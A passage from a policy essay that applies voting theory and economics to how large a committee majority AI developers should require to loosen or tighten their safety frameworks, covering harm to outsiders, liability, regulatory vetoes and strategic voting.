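rounded to the nearest whole number. Only the ratio of *d* to *e* matters. The speed of AI progress is therefore not enough to show that frameworks should be easier to amend. Delay would have to be getting more expensive faster than mistakes are.

Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, but that an urgent question can pass by a smaller margin, down to a single vote if the decision cannot wait. A dangerous new model raises a question that is both grave and urgent. If a committee had started work when OpenAI first formally suspected Astra, and taken a month to find seven votes, it would have missed the release. But with a quota of five, half the members could have hastily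 removed a safeguard from the most capable model the company had released.

The best voting rule can depend more on the shape of the cost curves than on their height. Buchanan and Tullock thought that where established rights are at stake, external costs might stay high until almost everyone has to agree. Suppose the external cost in the committee is 100 − 0.01*k*⁴, which is still 59 when eight members must agree and reaches zero only at ten. With the original decision costs, the total is 105 at a quota of six, 91 at eight and 50 at ten. Unanimity is now the best rule, and a bare majority is close to the worst. The external costs of publishing a model's weights might follow a curve like this, because nobody can take the weights back and any member might be the one who foresees the harm.

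All these calculations assume that the members do not know which side they will usually be on. A member who expects to win some votes and lose others will want a rule that serves the average member. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society with permanent factions, one of which already has the upper hand. In an AI company, the head of sales can guess that he will often favour loosening the commitments, and the head of safety can guess the opposite. If they negotiate the amendment rule just before a launch, each will ask for the quota that helps their own side. They are more likely to agree on a sensible quota while the next few models are still uncertain.

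### Harm from changes that fail

External costs fall to zero at unanimity only because the curve counts the harm a member suffers from changes that pass and leaves out the harm from changes that fail. The political philosopher Brian Barry criticised the scheme in *Political Argument* (1965), and Rae (1975) cited him in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, a longer attack on consensus as a political ideal. Rae also quoted the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". He observed that a strict unanimity rule lets a man refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes hungry.

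In an earlier paper, *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) counted both kinds of disappointment, when a member wants a change that the group rejects and when a member opposes a change that the group adopts. Rae assumed that each member was equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. For a committee of ten, these assumptions give the following chances for any one member in any one vote.

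| Members who must agree | Wanted change fails | Unwanted change passes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.7% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 25.0% | 12.7% | 37.7% |
| 7 | 37.3% | 4.5% | 41.8% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 1.0% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 0% | 49.9% |

Raising the quota from six to seven spares the member about eight unwanted changes in every hundred votes, but it also blocks about twelve wanted ones. If unwanted changes and blocked wanted changes count equally, five or six is the best quota and unanimity is the worst rule in the table. A higher quota makes sense only for someone who minds unwanted changes more than blocked ones. If an unwanted change counts *w* times as heavily as a blocked one, raising the quota from *k* to *k* + 1 is worthwhile when *w* is greater than *k*/(10 − *k*). Seven is the best quota when *w* is between 1.5 and about 2.3, and unanimity is best only when *w* is above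 9.

Rae's assumptions are crude. Real committee members influence one another, and he ignores that their votes may be evidence of how dangerous a model is. But his calculation shows how much more harmful supporters of high quotas must believe action is than inaction.

For a safety framework, the worry is that a needed tightening of the rules will fail to pass. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous ability that the framework does not cover, and somebody proposes restricting access to the model. Six of the ten members vote in favour, but the quota is seven, so the proposal fails and the developer releases the model in full compliance with its framework. Buchanan and Tullock's external-cost curve does not count any harm the model then causes as a cost of this vote.

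Fast progress makes this omission more serious. If the models stayed the same, an unchanged framework would leave the risk unchanged. When each model can do more than the last, the same framework covers a smaller share of the danger, so blocking a stricter rule has much the same effect as passing a looser one. Rae described an old council that required two-thirds of the votes in each of its three chambers, and then agreement among the chambers. He drily called this a fine hedge against doctrinal error, provided that the existing doctrine was altogether correct. The developers' existing frameworks have not been altogether correct. OpenAI's, for example, had no provision for several of the measures that the company took in August 2026.

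OpenAI took those measures anyway, which suggests that the objection has a limit. Most safety commitments set a minimum, so a developer can be more careful than its framework requires without amending it. Blocking a stricter rule does harm when managers would rather not take the extra care and the framework doesn't require it.

Buchanan and Tullock partly accounted for inaction. They wrote that when people fail to act together for their common benefit, the lost benefit is itself an external cost, and they counted bargains that never happen among the costs of reaching decisions. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), a sympathetic account on a political science blog, likewise says that one advantage of an easy rule is that opponents are less likely to block decisions one favours. On this reading, the committee can keep the same method and add an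 estimate of the harm from blocked changes. If blocked changes cost each member a further 0.5*k*², the effect is the same as doubling the decision cost, and the best quota falls from seven to five.

Their other defence relies on compensation. If the six would gain more from restricting access than the four would lose, the six should be able to offer the four something in return for passing the change. Buchanan and Tullock apply this to the factory, where a tax on the neighbours could pay for equipment to reduce the smoke. By the same logic, people at risk from an AI model would pay its developer to be careful. Many would reply that the developer had no right to expose them to the risk, and a voting rule cannot settle that dispute because it takes the starting point as given. Directors of a company also cannot decently sell their votes on a safety question, and a committee with a few weeks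 to decide has little time to bargain.

### One quota for loosening and another for tightening

A developer can answer much of the objection by setting different quotas for different kinds of change. Buchanan and Tullock vary the quota with how much a member stands to lose, not with whether the change makes a rule stricter or weaker. But with safety commitments, weakening a rule often puts more at stake than tightening it. A needless safeguard takes up the developer's time and reduces its revenue, but people may die if a necessary one is removed.

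With Rae's figures, if an unwanted loosening counts twice as heavily as a blocked one, the best quota for loosening is seven. If a blocked tightening counts twice as heavily as an unwanted one, *w* is 0.5 and the best quota for tightening is four. Any four members could then add a safeguard or prevent its removal.

The United States Supreme Court lets a minority act for the whole group, since four of the nine justices can make the court hear a case. Rae explains that this causes no trouble because agreeing to hear one case does not stop the court from hearing another. Similarly, adding one safeguard often does not prevent adding another. The arrangement would work less well when safeguards conflict, for instance if one group of four wanted to keep detailed records of what users do and another wanted to delete them for security.

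A developer could also change what happens when the committee fails to agree. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose work Buchanan and Tullock drew on, wanted near-unanimous consent for public spending. Rae points out that Wicksell's scheme required consent to continue spending as well as to increase it, so deadlock would end a programme instead of preserving it. A safety framework could similarly let permission to deploy a dangerous model expire unless the committee renewed it, so that failure to agree would leave the public with more protection.

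If the quotas differ, however, somebody has to decide which one applies to each change. Anthropic could have called its longer interval between evaluations a loosening, because it demanded less on paper, or a tightening, because it left time for better tests. If four members can pass a tightening and a bare majority can decide what counts as one, then six members can avoid the quota of seven for any loosening they can pass off as a tightening.

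Unnecessary safeguards would also accumulate. Four members could add a safeguard on a hunch, but seven would have to agree to remove it after the hunch proved wrong. A developer with a growing list of pointless duties has more reason to interpret them loosely, and may come to treat the important ones the same way.

A low quota for tightening has no effect if nobody proposes a tightening. At Anthropic, proposals to change the policy come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Rae warned that people who control a group's agenda can skew its decisions without any sinister motive, just by looking mainly for options that suit themselves. For the lower quota to work, the members most likely to want a tightening would need the right to put one to the vote.

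Even with the right to make proposals, the ten members would weigh costs to themselves. Every quota in this example is based on the costs a committee member expects to bear, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not on the committee.

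## When the people who bear the harm have no vote

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that the people who choose a voting rule will also bear any harm from the decisions made under it, which gives them a reason to choose carefully.

That premise fails when a company amends its own safety rules. Insiders have a say in the change and do the work of reaching a decision. But if a weaker safeguard helps someone carry out a large cyberattack, most of the damage falls on outsiders who had no say, such as hospitals, banks and households.

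In the example of the ten-member committee, let 100(1 − *k*/10)² now be the cost of bad amendments to everyone in the world, and let the insiders bear a share *s* of it. They still bear the whole decision cost, 0.5*k*². The quota that suits them best is

*k* = 20*s*/(2*s* + 1),

rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Insiders' share of the harm | Quota they choose | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
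| All of it | 7 | 33.5 |
| Half | 5 | 37.5 |
| A quarter | 3 | 53.5 |
| A tenth | 2 | 66 |
| A twentieth | 1 | 81.5 |

Insiders who bear a tenth of the harm choose a quota of two, which causes about twice the losses for the world that a quota of seven would. Even insiders who aren't reckless can make this choice, because a quota of seven would triple their own losses, from 8.4 to 25.4.

### Unanimous and harmful

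Requiring all ten insiders to agree does not solve the problem. Suppose loosening a commitment would gain them 5 in total and cause 50 in harm worldwide, including 2.5 to them. If they share the gain and the harm equally, each gains 0.5 and loses 0.25, so all ten vote in favour. The world, insiders included, is worse off by 45.

Like-minded insiders who bear a share *s* of the total harm *H* approve a loosening when their gain *G* exceeds *sH*, but the change is worthwhile only if *G* exceeds *H*. If *H* is 50 and *s* is a twentieth, they would unanimously pass any loosening that gained them more than 2.5, though any gain below 50 would be smaller than the harm. Lowering the quota for tightening doesn't help either. If the insiders would lose 5 from a new safeguard that prevents 50 in total harm, only 2.5 of that harm would have fallen on them, so none of them votes for it.

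A high quota protects outsiders only if some insider disagrees with the rest, perhaps out of conscience. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. But these employees may not have a vote on the safety framework.

### Paying the company to be careful

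The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people in a dispute like this would reach the efficient outcome whichever side the law favoured. In the example, outsiders would lose 47.5 if the safeguard were loosened, and insiders would gain a net 2.5. If outsiders paid insiders any amount between those two figures to keep the safeguard, both sides would be better off than if it were loosened.

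But the 47.5 may be spread over billions of people, none of whom loses enough to make negotiating worthwhile. Each would benefit from other people's payments even without contributing. They would also have to know about a change beforehand, and Anthropic does not have to give advance notice. A company that was paid to keep one safeguard would then have a reason to threaten to drop the others.

Some outsiders do have leverage over AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. Even if it is accurate, it helps only people whose work or money the developers want,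 and a patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers has no such leverage.

### When damages exceed the company's assets

Liability would make the insiders bear the cost of the harm after it occurred. If a developer had to pay for all the damage its models caused, and the committee acted in the developer's interest, *s* would be 1 and the committee would choose a quota of seven.

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed parties that are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Such a party takes too little care because it ignores any damage beyond its assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of the disaster from 2 per cent to 1 would be worth $10 billion to the world. But it would lower the developer's expected damages only from $2 billion to $1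 billion, so the developer would spend at most $1 billion on it. Liability has raised the insiders' share of the harm to a tenth, and at that share the committee chooses a quota of two.

If the disaster cost $200 billion, the developer would bear half the cost, and it would bear the full cost of any disaster below $100 billion. Liability therefore works for moderate accidents but weakens as accidents approach the scale that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

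The calculation changes if the developer pays only when it was at fault. A developer that adopted the safeguard would owe nothing, while one that left it out would face expected damages of $2 billion. It would therefore spend up to $2 billion on the safeguard, twice as much as before but only a fifth of what the safeguard is worth. Amodei favours this kind of liability, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that obeying safety regulations should not excuse a company from it. Amodei agrees that liability alone is not enough.

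A disaster might also destroy much of the developer's value just as the claims arrived. Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money, but the insurer would have little to base its prices on. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Who would need a seat

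Outsiders could instead have seats on the committee, but somebody would have to decide which outsiders. Under a common democratic principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who may vote. To avoid this, he proposed including everyone who might be affected by any decision the group could take. He accepted that this would mean giving almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. If people can use or steal an AI model from any country, decisions about it could affect almost everyone, and people not yet born may also have a claim to a say.

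No committee could seat everyone who bears the harm, so a few representatives would have to vote for the rest. On a committee of ten with a quota of seven, four representatives could block a loosening, but three could not, because the seven insiders could pass it without them. The quota makes no difference when all the members are like-minded insiders, but it starts to protect outsiders once their representatives have enough seats.

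A representative, however, bears no more of the harm than anybody else. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do not share in the gain from loosening a commitment, but they do not bear the other 47.5 of harm either, so they have to care about that harm anyway or answer to people who do. A company that picks its own outside representatives can also pick people who are likely to agree with it.

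Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter test from political theory, asking whether affected people can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. He rated six arrangements for governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments, and found them more consistently weak on this test than on the ability to correct or shut down AI systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but the test is useful here because consulting outsiders is not enough to pass it.

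Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a weaker form of inclusion, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, an evaluator can warn about a bad amendment but cannot vote against it.

### A public authority able to refuse

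A regulator can act for outsiders without first getting their money or consent. It can also stop a release before any damage occurs, so its power does not depend on the developer's assets.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although withdrawal and recall come only after the model has reached the market.

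American states have not gone as far. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that an Illinois law will soon require developers of the most capable models to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. They consider such laws only a slight advance on disclosure.

The US government has already stopped a release without any law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Outsiders could not tell whether the danger had passed or the company had bargained well. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power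 to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks any licensing scheme for model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Three American proposals would put a power of refusal into law: the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill covered in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026); a draft that Anthropic circulated privately to lawmakers, summarised by Baker Botts; and an outline that Amodei published on 30 November, described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

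| Proposal | Who can refuse | On what grounds | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The commerce secretary | The company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026 | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Release or use |
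| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Regulators | Unacceptable risk | Release, and training or use inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act would also address the amendment problem directly. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the act would require the largest developers to have licensed outside assessors judge whether their published frameworks, if followed, keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Insiders could still loosen a framework unanimously, but the new text might fail the assessment.

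Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking orders much harder to get. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in the article, objects that the draft does not mention the harm of failing to block. The judge would still hear about that harm, because the Commerce Department would have to prove the danger to get an order. But a judge who followed the draft's list literally would weigh the loss of 5 to insiders from blocking and could leave out the loss of 50 to the world from not blocking.

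When a developer drafts the law that lets outsiders refuse, insiders again choose the rule. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the parts of its proposal that would override state laws. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. His outline is also broader than the June proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was limited to power over deployment.

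Others suspect Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. The proposals partly meet this objection by covering only large developers. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

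None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the party will do about AI and think the states may move faster. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* covers a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for Congress to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Whatever Congress does, the foreigners whom Goodin's principle would include cannot vote in American elections.

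### What outsiders lose when somebody refuses

Outsiders also receive most of the benefits of AI, and insiders may undervalue those too. Suppose loosening a commitment would add 20 units to the risks outsiders face but bring them 60 units of benefit through better medicine and safer software. A regulator who counted only the risks would refuse the change and leave outsiders 40 units worse off. Regulators may well lean that way, because the public blames them for visible accidents but seldom for treatments that never arrived. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the American and European approval systems, partly because those systems assume that most candidates will fail.

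Amodei also recalls two older arguments against early regulation. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, and a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily (the Collingridge dilemma). Amodei believes a law written in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but a rule written for today's models could go out of date just as quickly.

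An outdated rule can also send users to a less careful developer. Suppose a careful developer's model causes 1 unit of expected harm per user under its existing commitment and would cause 1.5 under a looser one, while a rival's causes 4. If each has half the users, the average harm is 2.5. If loosening the commitment raises the careful developer's share to 80 per cent, the average falls to 2, so outsiders are safer even though the developer is less strict. Outsiders are worse off if its share stays below 60 per cent.

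This is a serious argument against holding one company to fixed commitments, but it depends on harm rising and falling with the number of users. A careless company might cause a catastrophe even with a small market share, in which case taking customers from it would achieve little. The developer asking to loosen its commitments also has an incentive to overestimate how many users it would win.

A law that binds every developer in a country removes much of the advantage of being careless there. Amodei similarly supports legislation because one company's failure could endanger the public even if most behaved well. American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models he estimates are six to twelve months behind, so the argument about rivals still has some force when those rivals are foreign.

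A regulator's veto should apply to dangerous training and releases by any developer. A veto over changes to safety frameworks would burden only the companies that had published demanding ones, so developers would learn to promise less. But the standards a regulator applies can go out of date too. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state safety laws, Hashim argues, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

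## How large a majority should be needed to loosen a commitment

A committee that represents outsiders well can still get its facts wrong. Suppose executives ask it to remove a safeguard because new tests suggest that the model is harmless without it. The committee could expose people to danger by agreeing when the tests are misleading, or make the developer keep a useless precaution by refusing when they are sound. Requiring a larger majority blocks more unjustified changes but also more justified ones.

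### The case for a simple majority

Rae found that a bare majority served the average committee member best when unwanted changes mattered as much as wanted changes being blocked. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that no other voting rule does as well, and Barberà and Jackson (2004) give a much shorter proof in *Choosing How to Choose*. Majority rule sides with the larger group in every vote, so no other rule can satisfy more people on average, however likely each member is to want change.

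The proof assumes that members who want a change gain as much from getting it as opponents gain from blocking it, and that there is no presumption in favor of the existing rule. Neither assumption suits a vote to remove a safeguard, because a mistake could kill people and the safeguard may rest on earlier evidence.

As with the committee of ten, the best quota rises once passing an unwanted loosening counts more heavily than blocking a wanted one. If it counts ten times as heavily, the best quota for a committee of nine is unanimity.

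This calculation assumes that each member votes according to what they personally stand to gain or lose. But members voting on a safeguard are mostly judging whether the model would be dangerous without it, and the answer is the same for all of them. If several people reach the same judgement independently, each additional person who agrees makes a mistake less likely, so a smaller majority may be enough.

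### Counting votes as evidence

In the early 1980s, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied how a committee should combine its members' judgements. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule in a more general setting in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. In the simplest case, each of *n* members judges independently and is right with probability *p*, above one half, and before the vote the loosening is as likely to be justified as not. Let *R* be the harm from a wrong loosening divided by the harm from a wrong refusal.

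If the loosening is justified, a member votes for it with probability *p*, and otherwise with probability 1 − *p*. Each vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds that it is justified by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same number. After *k* votes in favour and *n* − *k* against, the odds are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*). The committee should loosen the commitment if

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) > *R*.

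For nine members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the formula and the binomial distribution give these results.

| Votes needed | Odds that the loosening is justified if it gets exactly this many | Unjustified loosenings that pass | Justified loosenings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 to 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 13 to 1 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 69 to 1 | 0.43% | 54% |
| 8 | 377 to 1 | 0.04% | 80% |
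| 9 | 2,050 to 1 | 0.002% | 96% |

The committee should require six of its nine votes to loosen the commitment if *R* is 10, eight if *R* is 100, and all nine if *R* is 1,000. A committee voting on its members' private interests would have needed all nine even with *R* at 10. If *R* is above 2,050, the committee should not loosen the commitment on its members' judgement alone, even if they vote unanimously.

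A developer can estimate *R* only roughly. Suppose a needless safeguard costs $50 million in delay, and removing a necessary one adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so *R* is 20 and the quota is seven. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, *R* is 200 and the quota is eight. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the quota by only one vote here, because each vote that switches sides multiplies the odds by 5.4. The quota can still be far too low if the estimate leaves out most of the people who would bear the harm.

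The quota also depends on how accurately the members judge. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, seven votes are enough whether *R* is 100 or 1,000. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the committee needs eight votes when *R* is 10, and even a unanimous vote is not enough when *R* is 100. So if fast progress makes models harder to assess, as Anthropic has found with automated AI research, a developer should require wider agreement before loosening a commitment.

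The quota also depends on the prior odds that a proposed loosening is justified. If only one in four is, the quota at *R* = 10 rises from six to seven. Loosening an old safeguard is more likely to be justified if the evidence behind it is out of date, but executives under commercial pressure may also propose more unjustified loosenings.

Executives may propose the same loosening repeatedly. If six votes are needed, an unjustified loosening has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing in one vote, but a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten votes if the members judge it afresh each time. In practice they would remember their earlier views, so the second figure would be lower. A developer could still sensibly bar executives from reviving a rejected proposal without new evidence.

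### Members who stay away

The formula depends on how many more votes are cast for than against, not on the share in favour. A two-thirds majority is a lead of three votes in a group of nine, which gives odds of 13 to 1, but a lead of only one vote in a group of three, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1. If a framework requires two-thirds of those present, executives can weaken the test by calling the vote when most members are away.

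*Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) points out that comparisons of majority and supermajority rules usually neglect whether the quota is a share of all members or only of those voting. An absolute rule uses all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. This is safer for a vote to loosen a commitment, but it can be too strict. If *R* is 100 and one of the nine members is away, a vote of seven to one would be strong enough evidence, but an absolute quota of eight would block the change.

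### When nine judgements are really one

Members of a real committee rarely judge independently. They may all read the same summary of the tests, written by the staff who want the change. If all nine members follow that summary, and it is right 70 per cent of the time, their unanimous vote gives odds of 2.3 to 1, the same as one person's vote.

Even a small chance that all the members follow the summary makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. If that chance is one in ten, and they otherwise judge independently, a unanimous vote gives odds of 3.5 to 1 instead of 2,050 to 1. If the chance is one in a hundred, the odds are about 16 to 1, hardly better than those from an independent committee's vote of six to three. A vote of eight to one still gives odds of 377 to 1, because a committee that was following the summary would not have split.

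Shared incentives can have the same effect. If there is a one in ten chance that pressure from above would make every member vote yes whatever the facts, a unanimous vote gives odds of just 1.4 to 1. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts that may have been captured in this way and finds that a judge's dissent can make a conviction more trustworthy. It cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, which acquitted any defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. A developer could hardly copy that rule, because executives would soon learn to arrange one token dissent.

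Milder incentives require a higher quota instead. Suppose members who own shares in the company vote for 90 per cent of justified loosenings and 60 per cent of unjustified ones. A vote in favour then multiplies the odds that a loosening is justified by only 1.5, while a vote against divides them by four. A vote of eight to one gives odds of 6.4 to 1, and nine to none gives 38 to 1. At *R* = 10 this committee must be unanimous, although six votes would be enough if the members were independent and owned no shares.

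Adding members with no financial stake to the committee would help more than adding shareholders, because their votes to loosen a commitment are stronger evidence than shareholders' votes. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the group that reviews its framework, so their agreement may add little evidence beyond the leadership's own opinion. The members of any such committee would be more independent if some got their information directly from outside testers and each wrote down a judgement before hearing the others.

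### Why members may not vote as they judge

The table assumes that members vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a requirement of unanimity can give jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that if all the others think the defendant is guilty, her doubts are mistaken, and so vote to convict as well.

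If the committee of nine must be unanimous, a member whose own evidence counts against a loosening can affect the outcome only when the other eight vote for it. If those eight voted according to their own evidence, the evidence of all nine would give odds of 377 to 1 that the loosening was justified. If she thinks *R* is 10, she should therefore vote yes. But the others reason in the same way, so their yes votes are weaker evidence of what they know. In the equilibrium, where no member can do better by voting differently, members whose own evidence counts against the loosening still vote yes about 35 per cent of the time.

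| *R*, as members see it | Rule | Unjustified loosenings that pass | Justified loosenings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five votes | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | Unanimity | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | Six votes | 2.5% | 27% |
| 10 | Unanimity | 0.40% | 86% |

When *R* is 1, unanimity produces more errors of both kinds than a bare majority does. When *R* is 10, unanimity blocks more unjustified loosenings than a quota of six votes, but it lets through about 200 times as many as it would if members voted honestly. Its total expected loss is 72 per cent higher than that of the six-vote quota.

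Every member does best by voting honestly if the quota is the one the formula recommends for the members' own *R*. A stricter quota gives them a reason to vote strategically. Suppose *R* is 1,000 once the harm to outsiders is counted, but the members act as if it were 10. Under a unanimity rule, their strategic votes would cause the world almost five times as much loss as a flat ban on loosening. Raising the quota is therefore a poor substitute for choosing members who care about harm to outsiders.

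Experiments support part of this theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue about the right decision. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' decisions.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity for juries that can talk before they vote and can end in a mistrial. Company boards talk too, so a director with doubts can explain them and need not guess what the others know. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Discussion also makes members' judgements less independent, which is another reason for them to write down their own views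 first.

*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) raises a different objection to the case against unanimity, that the voting rule also affects what people propose. An executive who needs eight votes may propose a smaller loosening, or pay for better tests before going to the committee. If so, a higher quota increases the share of proposals that are justified, a benefit the table leaves out.

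### The 64 per cent rule

A well-known result in voting theory seems to offer a ready-made quota. When voters choose among three or more options, majority rule can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that requiring 64 per cent of the votes to replace the existing policy prevents such cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough.

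*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. The conditions are roughly that voters prefer options closer to their own ideal, and that these ideals cluster around a single centre. If the options differ in only one respect, such as how strict they are, a simple majority is enough to prevent cycles. With two respects the required share is five-ninths, and it approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent, as the number of respects grows.

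A 64 per cent rule could help a developer that kept rewriting the same commitment, first trading access limits for more monitoring and then monitoring for better protection of the model's weights. But a committee of nine is too small to have the smooth spread of opinion that the result requires. On such a committee, 64 per cent means six votes. Suppose three members rank the packages A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Each package then loses to another by six votes to three, so the committee could keep switching packages indefinitely unless it required seven votes.

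Caplin and Nalebuff's rule also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. Six votes out of nine happen to be enough for independent members when *R* is 10, but the same quota would be dangerously low when *R* is 100. The result is therefore a reason for a developer to require more than a bare majority for stability's sake, but it doesn't show that 64 per cent is safe.

### Uncertain gains and untrustworthy proposals

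Like Buchanan and Tullock, Aghion and Bolton (2003) started *Incomplete Social Contracts* with people who choose a quota before they know whether later decisions will help or hurt them. They found that if compensating the losers wasted resources, some form of majority voting would generally suit such people better than unanimity.

Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2004), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, worked out how the best quota depends on circumstances. In their model, a leader is good with probability *g* and proposes a useful reform, or is bad and tries to take people's wealth. The voters choose the quota in advance. Aghion and colleagues state their result as the share of voters needed to block the leader, so the share needed to pass a proposal is

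1/2 + 2*Ab*(1 − *g*)/(*gl*²*γ*).

Here *b* is the share of their wealth that people lose to a bad leader, *γ* is the scale of the gains from reform, *l* is how widely individual gains differ, and *A* is the uncertainty about gains that affects everyone alike. With *A* and *b* at 0.5, *l* at 1, *γ* at 1.25 and a leader who is good four times out of five, the formula gives a required majority of 60 per cent. If the leader is good only two times out of three, the required majority rises to 70 per cent. It returns to 60 per cent if the gains from reform also double.

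Greater uncertainty raises the quota in this model because whether a reform passes then depends more on events than on the number of votes it needs. Lowering the quota would let few extra reforms through, but a bad leader could still fully exploit the lower quota. Faster AI progress probably increases both the uncertainty, which raises the quota, and the gains from a timely change, which lower it.

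Its voters learn how the reform would affect them before they decide whether to block it, while an AI developer's committee usually has to vote before anyone knows how much harm a loosening will do. Unlike the committee's members, they also bear the loss from a bad leader themselves. The result about trust carries over best. A committee that doubts the motives of whoever proposes a loosening has good reason to require more votes.

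*Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* studies a closer parallel, a parliament that may run a deficit only if a supermajority approves. Under certain conditions, this rule works better than a strict ban or complete freedom. But if the governing majority is already large, bargaining for the remaining votes can distort what the parliament spends money on. An executive who is one vote short of loosening a safety commitment could similarly win over a committee member by offering an unrelated concession.

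### Would the committee keep its quota?

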